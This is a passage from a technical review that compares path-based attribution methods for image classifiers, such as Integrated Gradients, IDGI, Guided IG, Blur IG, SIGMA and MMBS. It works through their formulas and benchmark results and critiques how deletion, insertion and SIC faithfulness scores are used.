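| Both, steps of at most 1/50 | 0.218 | 1.130 |
| Both, steps of at most 1/200 | 0.279 | 0.939 |

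A path towards the baseline removes the most influential pixels first, as the deletion test does. It has the best deletion score in the table, but its insertion score is below IG's. The path towards the input, which resembles the insertion test, has the best insertion score but is no better than IG on deletion. SAMP gets both improvements by adding the two paths' maps.

SAMP's baselines also match those of the tests. It removes pixels towards black and adds them to a blurred image, as the deletion and insertion tests do here. When Zhang and colleagues used black for both directions, with steps of at most 1/50, the insertion score worsened from 1.130 to 0.779 and the deletion score from 0.218 to 0.254. They note that the scores are best when the baselines agree with those of the test.

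Smaller steps worsened SAMP's deletion score from 0.159 to 0.279, compared with 0.197 for IG, so SAMP's advantage on deletion depends on coarse steps. Coarse steps also resemble the batches of pixels that the test removes. The result is surprising because smaller steps should bring the sum closer to a true path integral, and in a separate check they did improve the agreement between the summed attributions and the change in output.

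SAMP++ has a smaller lead over IG and Guided IG on tests that are less similar to its algorithm. On handwritten digits, it scored 0.461 on μFidelity, which measures the correlation between the summed attributions of random groups of pixels and the drop in output when those pixels are removed. IG and Guided IG both scored 0.453. In the pointing game, which counts how often the highest attribution falls on the object, SAMP++ reached 80.75%, IG 76.31% and Guided IG 72.82%. RISE, which masks random parts of the image and uses no path, reached 87.33%.

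The gains from two opposite orders are therefore compatible, but they don't show which order divides credit correctly. Part of the gain may come from avoiding noise, which either order can do. In SAMP's case, a large part comes from building the path with steps that resemble the test's own.

### Sharing each step by squared gradients

Important direction gradient integration (IDGI) works on any existing path. For each step, Yang and colleagues take the change in output d and the gradient g at the start of the step, and give pixel i the share

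d · gᵢ² / Σₖ gₖ².

They derive this formula by replacing the step with a move along the gradient just long enough to change the output by d. The move has length d/|g|, and multiplying each pixel's part of it by that pixel's gradient gives the squares in the formula. The rest of the original step doesn't change the output, so they discard it as noise. The next step starts from the original path again.

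On the straight line through the ripple function, the gradient is (1.5, −0.5) everywhere. The squares are 2.25 and 0.25, so IDGI attributes 0.9 to x and 0.1 to y. The negative credit disappears, but the distortion remains, because the squared gradient still contains the ripple. (With the finer ripple, whose gradient is (10.5, −9.5), the split happens to be 0.55 to 0.45, since the ripple's two slopes are almost equal in size. Nothing guarantees such luck among thousands of pixels.)

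IDGI has a more basic problem that occurs even without ripple. It discards the part of each step that leaves the output unchanged, but that part can contain real contributions that cancel. For F = x − y, moving from (0, 0) to (2, 1) adds 2 through x and subtracts 1 through y. IDGI assigns 0.5 to each, although y lowered the output.

| Function and input | IG: x, y | IDGI: x, y | Integrated decision gradients, rescaled: x, y |
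|---|---|---|---|
| 3x + 2y at (1, 1) | 3, 2 | 3.46, 1.54 | 3, 2 |
| x − y at (2, 1) | 2, −1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 2, −1 |
| Ripple function at (1, 1) | 1.50, −0.50 | 0.90, 0.10 | 1.50, −0.50 |
| Ripple with a plateau at (1, 1) | 1.50, −0.50 | 0.84, 0.16 | 0.70, 0.30 |

IDGI gets even 3x + 2y wrong, where the right answer isn't in dispute, because squaring exaggerates the larger coefficient. The same row shows that linearity fails, since explaining 3x and 2y separately would give 3 and 2. Yang and colleagues accept the loss of linearity but argue that people usually want to explain a complex network rather than a weighted sum of models. That is a fair defence of dropping the axiom in general, but a weaker defence of a wrong answer for a linear model.

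If the output never falls along the path, every IDGI attribution is positive or zero, so IDGI meets the no-cancellation condition that Salek and Enguehard propose. The ripple shows that a map can meet this condition and still divide the credit badly.

The formula also does not depend on how much a pixel's value changes. A black pixel can therefore receive credit even when the baseline is a black image, which solves the problem of the black beetle. But this means a feature can get credit for a change in output even if its own value never changed.

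IDGI satisfies completeness with any number of steps because each step's shares sum to d by construction, so the usual completeness check can't detect too few steps. The number of steps still matters, as Singhi and Kumari point out, because the length d/|g| comes from a linear approximation to the output that holds only over short distances.

### Weighting steps by the change in output

*Integrated Decision Gradients* keeps the gradients as they are but gives more weight to steps on which the output changes quickly:

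IDGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂xᵢ) · (dF/dα) dα.

The method corrects for saturation but not for curvature. On a plateau, dF/dα is zero, so the gradients there get no weight, however large they are. The method therefore does well on the ripple with a plateau, where it keeps only the gradients from the climb. On the plain ripple function, the output rises at a constant rate, so every step has the same weight and the method returns the same distorted attributions as IG.

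The paper presents a new axiom that flat stretches of the path, where the output doesn't change, get zero credit. It concludes that its method is the only path method that satisfies this axiom. IDGI also gives these stretches zero credit.

A second theorem carries IG's axioms over to the new method by measuring progress along the path in units of output instead of α. The change of variable is valid, but pixels that move at a constant speed in α generally don't do so in units of output, and the proof keeps the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) as if they did. Summing the formula over all pixels gives

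Σᵢ IDGᵢ = ∫₀¹ (dF/dα)² dα,

which is generally different from the change in output. If the output rises steadily from 0 to 1, the attributions sum to 1. If it makes the same rise in the first fifth of the path, the slope there is 5 and they sum to 25 × 0.2 = 5. The table above therefore rescales them. Doubling the output would quadruple them, so linearity fails too.

Rescaling one map doesn't change the ranking of its pixels, so it hardly matters for most scores. Falling outputs are a bigger problem. For F = −x, as x goes from 0 to 1, the gradient and dF/dα are both −1, so their product gives x an attribution of +1 even though x lowers the output by 1.

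Because the weights can be large on a short stretch, evenly spaced steps may miss most of what counts. The method therefore samples in two passes:

1. Evaluate the output at N evenly spaced points on the straight line.
2. Divide M gradient computations among the intervals in proportion to how much the output rises in each.
3. Weight each gradient by dF/dα and by the width of the path it represents, then add up the results.

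The experiments set both N and M to 50. In one example, the logit climbs from 0 to 7.2 in the first fifth of the path, and 31 of the 50 gradients are taken there. The resulting map looked as good as one from 600 evenly spaced steps. But with a black baseline, the images on this stretch have at most 20% of their normal brightness, so the "decision" is the point where the network first recognises a very dark photograph, and a different baseline could move it.

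### Random steps and rescaled maps

The self-guided integrated gradient method for attribution (SIGMA) starts at the input and lowers the model's confidence without following the gradient. At each step, Henry and colleagues draw a random pattern of +1 and −1 over the pixels. They measure the confidence after adding and after subtracting a small multiple of the pattern, then move the image in whichever direction lowers the confidence. The path stops when confidence in the class falls below 1%.

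Every pixel moves by the same amount in a step, and chance decides which pixels rise and which fall. An ordinary path integral would multiply each gradient by this random movement. SIGMA instead leaves out the movement and rescales the whole gradient map so that its sum matches the drop in confidence:

Aᵢ = Σₖ gₖ,ᵢ · (Fₖ₋₁ − Fₖ) / Σⱼ gₖ,ⱼ.

Here gₖ,ᵢ is the gradient for pixel i after step k, and Fₖ is the confidence at that point. The formula forces the attributions to sum to the total drop in confidence. Any map with a nonzero sum, even one of random numbers, would satisfy completeness under this formula, so completeness is not evidence that the attributions are right.

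The division causes problems when positive and negative gradients nearly cancel. Suppose the confidence drops by 0.05 in a step with three pixels.

| Gradients | Sum | Attributions from this step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60, −0.20, 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.06, −0.02, 0.01 |
| 0.60, −0.50, −0.09 | 0.01 | 3.00, −2.50, −0.45 |
| 0.60, −0.50, −0.11 | −0.01 | −3.00, 2.50, 0.55 |

The drop is the same in all three rows, but when the gradients sum to nearly zero, the attributions are fifty times larger, and a tiny change in one gradient reverses all their signs. If the sum is exactly zero, the formula is undefined. The sum is the rate at which the confidence would change if every pixel became brighter by the same amount, and there is no obvious reason why a step should count more when that rate is near zero. The published formula has no safeguard against this, so a few such steps could dominate the map.

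Henry and colleagues motivate the rescaling with the one-photograph test mentioned earlier. Gradients from the sensitive stretch of the path had an SIC of 0.92, compared with 0.69 for those from the saturated stretch. The total map scored 0.93, so including the saturated stretch made little difference.

They then tested 1,000 ImageNet photographs on each of four networks, as well as 1,000 lung scans with nodules and 1,000 X-rays of baggage. SIGMA's maps are averages over seven random paths.

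| Data and score | IG | Guided IG | IG² | SIGMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet50, SIC | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| ImageNet, InceptionV3, SIC | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| ImageNet, MobileNetV2, SIC | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| ImageNet, vision transformer, SIC | 0.76 | 0.73 | – | 0.75 |
| Lung scans, SIC | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| Lung scans, pointing game | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.34 | 0.58 |
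| Baggage X-rays, SIC | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| Baggage X-rays, pointing game | 0.23 | 0.53 | 0.14 | 0.58 |

SIGMA has the best SIC except on the vision transformer, but it leads the next method by only 0.01 to 0.04. Henry and colleagues also observe that averaging more paths makes the maps smoother, and IG and Guided IG each used only one path. A fairer test would average those two methods over several baselines or slightly noisy inputs.

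On the lung scans, IG's highest attribution fell inside the marked nodule 94% of the time, compared with 58% for SIGMA, although SIGMA had the higher SIC. Nodules are often bright spots against dark lung tissue, and IG multiplies each average gradient by the pixel's distance from black. Some of IG's success may therefore come from the nodules' brightness rather than from the network. No one has separated these two explanations on these images.

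Running several random paths gives an estimate of how much each pixel's attribution varies between paths. A small standard error means that the paths give similar attributions, but this could also happen if the rescaling biased them all in the same way. SIGMA still has a baseline, although Henry and colleagues call the method baseline-free. As with Blur IG, the baseline is the far end of the path, which here is a noisy version of the input that the network no longer recognises.

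### New weights against new paths

IDGI allows the cleanest comparison, because Yang and colleagues applied it to three paths. They tested 11 ImageNet networks, using 33,000 to 39,000 correctly classified photographs for each. Two of the networks are typical of the rest.

| Network and score | IG | Guided IG | Blur IG | IG + IDGI | Guided IG + IDGI | Blur IG + IDGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
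| InceptionV3, insertion | 0.348 | 0.368 | 0.305 | 0.478 | 0.460 | 0.446 |
| InceptionV3, SIC | 0.087 | 0.061 | 0.171 | 0.294 | 0.286 | 0.232 |
| InceptionV3, localization AUC | 0.679 | 0.664 | 0.696 | 0.811 | 0.799 | 0.790 |
| ResNet50V2, insertion | 0.338 | 0.364 | 0.256 | 0.431 | 0.403 | 0.380 |
| ResNet50V2, SIC | 0.077 | 0.067 | 0.099 | 0.210 | 0.201 | 0.158 |
| ResNet50V2, localization AUC | 0.698 | 0.698 | 0.690 | 0.798 | 0.775 | 0.746 |

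Averaged over all 11 networks, adding IDGI to the straight line raised the insertion score by 0.12, while replacing the straight line with Guided IG's path raised it by about 0.01. When all three methods used IDGI, the straight line had the best insertion, SIC and localization scores on every network. Singhi and Kumari later reran the experiments and confirmed most of IDGI's gains, but found some exceptions.

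These results count against the idea that the path is the main problem, but they don't prove that IDGI removes noise. IDGI changes three things at once: it squares the gradients, drops the pixel's distance from the baseline and weights each step by the change in output. Dropping the distance can't explain the results by itself, because the plain gradient at the input also lacks it and had the lowest insertion score on every network. Yang and colleagues didn't test the other two changes separately.

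*Integrated Decision Gradients* isolates the effect of how steps are weighted. It compares methods on 5,000 ImageNet photographs. One of them, Left-IG, follows the straight-line path only until the output has made 90% of its change.

| Method | ResNet-101, insertion | ResNet-101, deletion | ResNeXt, insertion | ResNeXt, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.498 | 0.181 | 0.276 | 0.101 |
| Left-IG | 0.535 | 0.148 | 0.299 | 0.078 |
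| Guided IG | 0.547 | 0.155 | 0.296 | 0.082 |
| AGI | 0.561 | 0.172 | 0.307 | 0.104 |
| Integrated decision gradients | 0.592 | 0.108 | 0.324 | 0.068 |

Left-IG, which cuts the straight line short, worked about as well as Guided IG, which takes a new path. Guided IG was ahead on insertion for ResNet-101, while Left-IG was ahead on deletion for both networks. Weighting the steps roughly doubled Guided IG's gain in insertion over IG and also beat AGI, which changes both the path and the baseline.

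Another test on ResNet-101 measured the effects of the weights and the sampling separately. With evenly spaced steps, the weights alone raised the insertion score from 0.513 to 0.546. Adaptive sampling alone raised it to 0.532, and using both raised it to 0.586. The sampling removes part of the plateau, although it should only make the integral more accurate, because an interval with less than 1% of the rise is allotted less than half a sample, which is rounded down to zero.

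Myana and colleagues report that reweighting with IDGI takes the same order of computation per step as IG. It therefore makes sense to compare any proposed path with a reweighted straight line as well as with plain IG.

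## Independent comparisons of the path variants

Researchers who propose a path choose the settings and competing methods for their own experiments, so tests by other people are a useful check. Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) compared 11 attribution methods in *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, and Singhi and Kumari reran IG, Guided IG and Blur IG on ten networks. Neither team proposed a path. Some papers that promote a new method also include useful results for older ones, since their authors have a stake in the new method but not in whether Guided IG beats the straight-line path.

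### Three networks and a random control

Kowsar and colleagues tested path variants on 5,000 ImageNet photographs and ten medical datasets, using three networks: ResNet-50, a vision transformer (ViT) and the image encoder of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. They scored only images that the network classified correctly. As a control, they integrated gradients along five randomly chosen directions. If a designed path scores no better than this control, its design adds nothing. The table gives the ImageNet results.

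| Method | ResNet-50, insertion | ResNet-50, deletion | ViT, insertion | ViT, deletion | CLIP, insertion | CLIP, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.320 | 0.055 | 0.404 | 0.143 | 0.298 | 0.068 |
| Guided IG | 0.279 | 0.038 | 0.390 | 0.068 | 0.307 | 0.065 |
| Blur IG | 0.259 | 0.049 | 0.349 | 0.100 | 0.268 | 0.066 |
| Random directions | 0.149 | 0.082 | 0.240 | 0.169 | 0.165 | 0.106 |
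| Gradient at the input | 0.187 | 0.086 | 0.257 | 0.163 | 0.173 | 0.093 |

IG, Guided IG and Blur IG all beat the random directions on both scores for all three networks. The random directions did about as well as the plain gradient. So it matters where the path goes, at least on photographs.

The choice between the designed paths is less clear. On ResNet-50 and the ViT, Guided IG and Blur IG improved deletion but worsened insertion. On CLIP, the three deletion scores were within 0.003 of each other.

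Guided IG's uneven splits of credit could produce this pattern. Suppose a model computes 0.55x₁y₁ + 0.45x₂y₂, with a tiny extra slope in x₁ and x₂. IG ranks the features pair by pair: x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂. Guided IG gives almost all the credit to x₁ and x₂, so it ranks them first. If removed features are set to zero, removing x₁ and x₂ eliminates both products, but restoring only x₁ and x₂ recovers almost none of the output. The deletion score improves from 0.35 with IG to about 0.24 with Guided IG, and the insertion score worsens from 0.40 to about 0.26. Nobody has checked whether this happens in the networks Kowsar and colleagues used.

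Combining IG with SmoothGrad is a much simpler change, and it had a larger effect on insertion. It raised the score to 0.501 on ResNet-50, 0.493 on the ViT and 0.397 on CLIP. The deletion scores hardly changed.

### The medical datasets

The ten medical datasets include blood cells, tissue slides, skin lesions, retinal scans and CT images of organs. With three networks, there are 30 combinations. Each method's score on a combination is its insertion score minus its deletion score, and the next table counts how often each method scored higher.

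| Method | Better than IG | Better than random directions |
|---|---|---|
| IG | – | 25 of 30 |
| Guided IG | 15 of 30 | 24 of 30 |
| Blur IG | 4 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Random directions | 4 of 30 | – |

Guided IG was worse than IG in 13 combinations and tied in two, so overall it won about as often as it lost. Blur IG beat IG no more often than the random directions did. Kowsar and colleagues enlarged the small medical images to 224 by 224 pixels. Enlarging adds no fine detail, which may put Blur IG at a disadvantage because its path restores detail step by step.

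On PathMNIST, a dataset of tissue slides, the random directions had a better average rank with ResNet-50 (4.33) than IG (6.83), Blur IG (7.50) or Guided IG (8.67). The raw scores were closer. Insertion was 0.362 for the random directions and 0.351 for Guided IG, and deletion was 0.355 and 0.380, respectively. Insertion scores for all 11 methods were between 0.326 and 0.378. The order in which pixels appear barely matters on these images, so the ranks mostly magnify small differences.

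The differences between Guided IG and IG were much larger on the retinal cross-sections in OCTMNIST, and which method did better depended on both the score and the network. On ResNet-50, Guided IG had a better deletion score than IG (0.095 against 0.146) but a far worse insertion score (0.330 against 0.612). The result was reversed on CLIP, where Guided IG had the better insertion score (0.813 against 0.672) and the worse deletion score (0.648 against 0.320).

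### How far to trust these numbers

The spread reported with each average is wider than most of the gaps between methods. For ResNet-50 insertion on ImageNet, IG scored 0.320 ± 0.23 and Guided IG 0.279 ± 0.22. If these spreads are standard deviations across images, as their size suggests, the methods will often rank differently on a single photograph. The averages are precise to within about 0.01 because they cover thousands of photographs. The breast ultrasound dataset has only 156 images, so differences of a few hundredths there mean little.

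The number of steps is a bigger concern for Guided IG. Kowsar and colleagues used 50 steps, whereas the inventors of Guided IG used 200, as did *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*. With a quarter of the steps, each selected pixel moves four times as far at a time. Singhi and Kumari found that the scores of IG and Blur IG improved little beyond about 32 steps. They lacked the computing power to vary the number of steps for Guided IG, which probably needs more of them.

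In the supplement to *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, the PIC and AIC columns are identical to three decimals for every method, network and dataset, even though they should measure different things. PIC should give the network's confidence in partly restored images, and AIC should show whether the network still classifies them correctly. Because the columns match, the average rank counts the same numbers twice.

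The average ranks also differ between the paper and its supplement. For the ViT on ImageNet, the paper ranks Guided IG behind IG (7.00 against 6.67), while the supplement ranks it ahead (4.33 against 5.17). The paper's overall ranking covers 11 methods but goes up to 12. The raw insertion and deletion scores are a better guide than these ranks.

Two of the 30 combinations should probably not count, because ResNet-50 assigned nearly every image to the same class. Guided IG beats IG in 14 of the remaining 28.

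### Guided IG depends on the version

Schut, van Liere and van Leeuwen (2026), in *Monte Carlo Multi-Feature Baseline Shapley (MMBS)*, tested two versions of Guided IG while proposing a method of their own. One follows the published algorithm and moves 10% of the pixels at a time. The other, from the software library maintained by the inventors' group, moves 25% by default and limits the step size differently. Both used 256 steps. The table gives deletion scores, where lower is better, for about 1,000 images per network.

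| Method | Small network, Fashion-MNIST | ResNet-50, ImageNet | ViT, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.216 | 0.060 | 0.118 |
| Guided IG, as published | 0.341 | 0.102 | 0.071 |
| Guided IG, library version | 0.207 | 0.044 | 0.106 |
| IG with SmoothGrad | 0.093 | 0.033 | 0.075 |
| Guided IG as published, with SmoothGrad | 0.161 | 0.032 | 0.024 |
| MMBS | 0.057 | 0.014 | 0.023 |
| Random order of pixels | 0.537 | 0.160 | 0.514 |

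The library version beat IG by modest margins on all three networks. The published version was clearly worse than IG on two of them but much better on the ViT. The library version's scores may stay closer to IG's because moving more pixels at a time makes the path more like the straight line, where all pixels move together. The choice of version can therefore decide whether Guided IG beats IG, and a paper that reports only "Guided IG" leaves that choice unclear.

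Singhi and Kumari used the original code and got a different pattern of results across metrics. Guided IG had a higher insertion score than IG on eight of ten ImageNet networks, with an average gain of less than 0.02 over all ten. But it did not beat IG on any network on the softmax information curve or the accuracy information curve, which records whether the classification is right instead of how confident the model is. On InceptionV3, for example, Guided IG's accuracy score was 0.128 and IG's was 0.195. Kowsar and colleagues also found that Guided IG scored lower than IG on the confidence curve for ResNet-50 and CLIP, though not for the ViT.

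*Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* provides the clearest support for Guided IG, which it scored on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with ResNet-50 and a ViT. Guided IG beat IG on all four measures with both networks, and the 95% confidence intervals never overlapped. With ResNet-50, 58% of Guided IG's positive attribution fell on the object, compared with 52% for IG. Sensitivity-n, another of the measures, tests how well the attributions of a random group of pixels predict the change in output when those pixels are removed. Guided IG scored 0.036 and IG 0.020, but a perfect prediction would score 1, so attributions from both methods predict almost nothing about the effect of removing a random group.

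Martino and Tschiatschek also found that Guided IG scored better than IG on both insertion and deletion for four ResNets and Inception-v3. The next table shows the results for ResNet-50. Higher scores are better except for deletion.

| Test | Score | IG | Guided IG | Blur IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kowsar and colleagues | Insertion | 0.320 | 0.279 | 0.259 |
| Kowsar and colleagues | Deletion | 0.055 | 0.038 | 0.049 |
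| Singhi and Kumari | Insertion | 0.062 | 0.057 | 0.241 |
| Martino and Tschiatschek | Insertion | 0.481 | 0.527 | 0.621 |
| Martino and Tschiatschek | Deletion | 0.226 | 0.183 | 0.128 |
| Schut and colleagues | Deletion | 0.060 | 0.102 or 0.044 | – |
| *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* | Insertion minus deletion, ranked by size | 0.080 | 0.133 | 0.199 |
| *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* | Insertion minus deletion, positive attributions only | 0.076 | 0.104 | 0.085 |

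IG's insertion score ranges from 0.062 to 0.481 on ResNet-50, so only comparisons within a row make sense. The networks also differ slightly, because different sets of trained weights for ResNet-50 are in circulation. Guided IG's advantage is most consistent on deletion, where only the published version in Schut and colleagues' test does worse than IG. On insertion, the teams disagree about which method is better.

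### Blur IG depends on how pixels are ranked

Blur IG scores best of the three in some rows and worst in others. Much of this variation may come from how the tests treat negative attributions. A test that ranks pixels by absolute value puts a pixel with an attribution of −5 near the top, while one that ranks by signed value puts it at the bottom.

In the last two rows of the table, Blur IG led IG by 0.119 on ResNet-50 when pixels were ranked by the magnitude of their attributions. When only positive attributions counted, the lead shrank to 0.009, which is within the margin of error. On the ViT, it shrank from 0.202 to 0.060. Blur IG seems good at finding pixels that matter but worse at identifying whether they count for or against the class. Its Sensitivity-n on ResNet-50, which depends on the sign, was 0.003 ± 0.004, no better than chance.

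The fill also matters. The tests in the last two rows, like those by Martino and Tschiatschek, used a blurred fill, which may favour a path made of blurred images.

Singhi and Kumari's results for Blur IG are harder to explain. Blur IG beat IG on insertion by large margins on four networks and lost on the other six. Its score was 0.430 on ResNet101V2 but 0.140 on ResNet152V2, and 0.256 on VGG19 but 0.039 on VGG16. IG's scores hardly differed within either pair. The same path shouldn't give such different results on such closely related networks, so a difference in the code or preprocessing seems more likely. Singhi and Kumari were repeating experiments by Yang and colleagues, who had found that Blur IG scored lower than IG on ResNet50V2, whereas in the rerun it scored much higher.

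### Adversarial, manifold and geodesic paths

Fewer people have tested the other paths independently. Martino and Tschiatschek included four of them in their comparison.

| Method | ResNet-50, insertion | ResNet-50, deletion | ResNet-152, insertion | ResNet-152, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.481 | 0.226 | 0.587 | 0.324 |
| Geodesic IG | 0.527 | 0.159 | 0.651 | 0.229 |
| Manifold IG | 0.491 | 0.238 | 0.609 | 0.333 |
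| AGI | 0.423 | 0.257 | 0.538 | 0.358 |
| IG² | 0.424 | 0.233 | 0.539 | 0.343 |

Geodesic IG beat IG on both insertion and deletion on all four ResNets and on Inception-v3, in line with the results in the paper that introduced it. It also beat Guided IG on deletion on all five networks. Manifold IG did worse than IG on deletion on all five, and its results against IG on insertion were mixed.

AGI and IG² both had worse insertion and deletion scores than IG on all five networks, contrary to their inventors' findings. IG² was only slightly worse on deletion for some networks, but its insertion scores were 0.046 to 0.065 lower than IG's. Tests by Akhtar and Jalwana had already raised doubts about AGI, and tests by Henry and colleagues had done the same for IG².

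Settings could be part of the reason, since people who compare many methods tend to save time on the slow ones. The Spectral IG paper ran IG² with 201 steps instead of the 500 its inventors used on ImageNet, and AGI with 10 rival classes instead of 20. The tests may also measure the wrong thing for these two methods, because a map of what separates a koala from a polecat doesn't have to include every pixel needed to recognise a koala in a blurred picture. For someone who wants that kind of contrast, a low insertion score counts less against these methods than it would against Guided IG.

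### Many random paths instead of one good one

MMBS, the method Schut and colleagues propose, had the lowest deletion score on all three of their networks. It also uses random paths, so it is worth comparing with the random control.

The method divides the pixels into random groups and moves one group at a time in a straight line from the baseline to the input. It averages the attributions over many random orders of the groups. The method is equivalent to IG when all pixels are in one group, and it gives the Shapley value when each group has one pixel. Schut and colleagues used eight groups and 1,024 orders.

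Random directions were the weakest path in Kowsar and colleagues' ImageNet test, while MMBS, which averages over random orders, was the best method here. The two procedures are very different. Every MMBS path leads from the baseline to the real image, so its attributions account for the change in output between them. MMBS also averages over a thousand paths, compared with the random control's five directions, so an error peculiar to one path has little effect on its final map.

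This takes 8,192 gradients per image, compared with 256 for IG. At the speed measured when running one order at a time, that is almost four minutes per image on ResNet-50. The extra computation alone doesn't explain the lead, because IG with SmoothGrad used 6,400 gradients and its deletion score on ResNet-50 was still more than twice as high (0.033 against 0.014).

MMBS outperforms IG less consistently when the deleted pixels are filled with something other than the baseline. Schut and colleagues compared the two methods on ResNet-50 using five baselines and five kinds of fill. MMBS did better in all five comparisons where the fill matched the baseline, but in only 12 of the 20 where it didn't. With a black baseline and a white fill, MMBS scored 0.183 and IG scored 0.080.

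### Outside photographs, and tests with known answers

*Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* also includes tests on three tabular datasets, covering bike hire, house prices and wine quality. Its proposed method, Reveal-IG, starts with a wide range of possible values for each feature and gradually narrows it to the actual value, instead of moving from one input to another. It then attributes the changes in the model's average output along this path.

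One test reveals the features from highest to lowest attribution, then from lowest to highest, and scores each attribution method by the gap between the two prediction curves. Reveal-IG scored higher than IG on bike hire (0.973 against 0.819) and wine (1.438 against 1.371), but slightly lower on house prices (2.183 against 2.229). KernelSHAP, which needs no gradients, beat both on all three datasets.

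The same paper examines functions of two features, which are simple enough to view in full. In one example, the function has a bump far from the input being explained. IG's attributions changed sharply when the bump moved onto the straight line between the baseline and the input, even though it was still far from the input. Reveal-IG's attributions changed less. This shows that distant parts of the function can affect the attributions, but it doesn't establish which attributions are correct.

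*AttributionLab* (2023) tests attribution methods on synthetic images, using a controlled model whose reasons for its outputs are known in advance. The images have a dark grey background, with a value of 20 out of 255 in each colour channel. IG passed the test with that grey as the baseline but failed with black. The experiment varied the baseline and kept the straight line, so it did not directly test other paths. But if such a small error in the baseline can make IG fail, a path that improves on black-baseline IG may partly be compensating for the wrong baseline.

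Another approach is to train a real network so that the cause of its prediction is known. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) trains a network to respond to a hidden trigger, then replaces the pixels that an attribution map ranks highest with those of the clean image. If those pixels cover the trigger, the network should return to its normal prediction. The method requires that nothing except the trigger changes the prediction, which an earlier benchmark of this kind couldn't guarantee. Running IG, Guided IG and Blur IG on such a network, from the same baseline, would test the paths without relying on human outlines of the object.

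## What the faithfulness scores reward

A higher score shows that an attribution map reflects the model more accurately only if the score measures mainly what the model depends on. All the usual scores are also affected by other properties of the map, such as its smoothness. A new path can change the score by changing those properties, without making the explanation more accurate.

### Three rankings of four equal patches

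Suppose a photograph of a cow consists of four patches: head, body, left grass and right grass. The classifier's confidence is 1 if it sees at least one cow patch and at least one grass patch, and 0 otherwise. The four patches are equally important, and on a smooth version of this function IG gives each of them 1/4. In practice, small errors in the attributions will still rank the patches, and the scores depend on that ranking. Both tests in the table use blank patches in place of missing ones.

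| Ranking | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Localization AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head, body, left grass, right grass | 0.375 | 0.375 | 1 |
| Left grass, right grass, head, body | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0 |
| Head, left grass, body, right grass | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.75 |

As with Guided IG's uneven splits, ranking both cow patches first improves the deletion score but worsens the insertion score, and alternating between cow and grass does the opposite. A path that only reorders patches with nearly equal attributions can therefore improve one score by 0.25 and worsen the other by the same amount.

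Localization gives the first two rankings the best and the worst possible AUC, although the classifier treats cow and grass alike.

### Deletion and unfamiliar images

Deleting pixels removes information, but it also produces images unlike any the network has seen. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues measured how much this lowers accuracy in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018). Their ResNet-50 classified 76.7% of ImageNet photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, accuracy fell to 0.5%. A network trained from scratch on images damaged in the same way reached 63.5%, so most of the original drop came from the images being unfamiliar.

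A map could exploit this by ranking first the pixels that most confuse the network when altered. Elliott, Law and Russell (2019) tested a similar idea in *Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball*. They searched for a small change to the photograph that altered a VGG-19 network's prediction, and used the size of the change at each pixel as the map. In a second version, they penalised changes to the network's intermediate activations, which made the search concentrate on the object. They averaged the scores over 5,000 ImageNet photographs.

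| Map | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial change | 0.10 | 0.42 |
| Adversarial change, map blurred (σ = 2.5) | 0.15 | 0.54 |
| Penalised change | 0.07 | 0.54 |
| Penalised change, map blurred (σ = 5) | 0.12 | 0.63 |
| Photograph minus its blurred copy (σ = 2.5) | 0.14 | 0.59 |
| Gradient at the input | 0.19 | 0.51 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.11 | 0.64 |

The plain adversarial map beat Grad-CAM on deletion but had the lowest insertion score of all the maps tested. This fits the suspicion about deletion but doesn't prove it, because turning a pixel grey differs from making the adversarial change. An adversarial search doesn't guarantee a good deletion score either, since AGI did worse than IG on deletion in its inventors' own experiments.

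### Insertion and smooth maps

Blurring a finished map adds no information about the network, but in the table it raised the penalised map's insertion score from 0.54 to 0.63 and worsened its deletion score from 0.07 to 0.12. The insertion score probably rose because isolated pixels restored to a blurred photograph look like speckle, while a connected patch contains recognisable texture. A map made by subtracting a blurred copy from the photograph doesn't use the network, yet it beat the gradient on both scores.

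The scores are less informative when a method has been trained to optimize them. *Learn to Rank* (2026) trains an attribution method on differentiable versions of deletion and insertion, so good results on those scores mainly show that the training worked.

### Does a blurred start favour some paths?

The softmax information curve (SIC) and the usual insertion test both start from a blurred image, so they test only what blurring removed. Suppose a beach classifier gets 0.5 of its confidence from a broad bright sky and 0.4 from fine ripples in the sand. The sky adds more confidence than the ripples when each is measured against a black image, so a map with a black baseline should rank the sky first. But the sky is still visible in the blurred image, so the classifier's confidence starts at 0.5. Restoring the ripples raises it to 0.9, while restoring the sky has no effect.

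If each region accounts for half of the file size that restoration adds, ranking the sky first gives an SIC of 0.67 and ranking the ripples first gives 0.89. The test therefore gives a higher score to the ranking that Blur IG would produce, because Blur IG's baseline already contains the sky too. Using file size on the horizontal axis reduces this effect, because a smooth sky adds few bytes. If the sky accounts for only 10% of the added file size, the scores are 0.76 and 0.80.

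In the experiments by Yang, Wang and Bilgic, Blur IG had the best SIC of the three unmodified paths on InceptionV3 and ResNet50V2, but the worst insertion score. A bias towards blurred baselines could contribute to this, though nobody has isolated its effect.

SIC also fails to penalize some mistakes. Walker, Simon and colleagues (2024) explain in *Attribution Quality Metrics with Magnitude Alignment* that the score's curve is never allowed to fall. If restoring a misleading region lowers the confidence from 0.8 to 0.5, a curve that keeps the highest value so far stays at 0.8.

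### Retraining after removal

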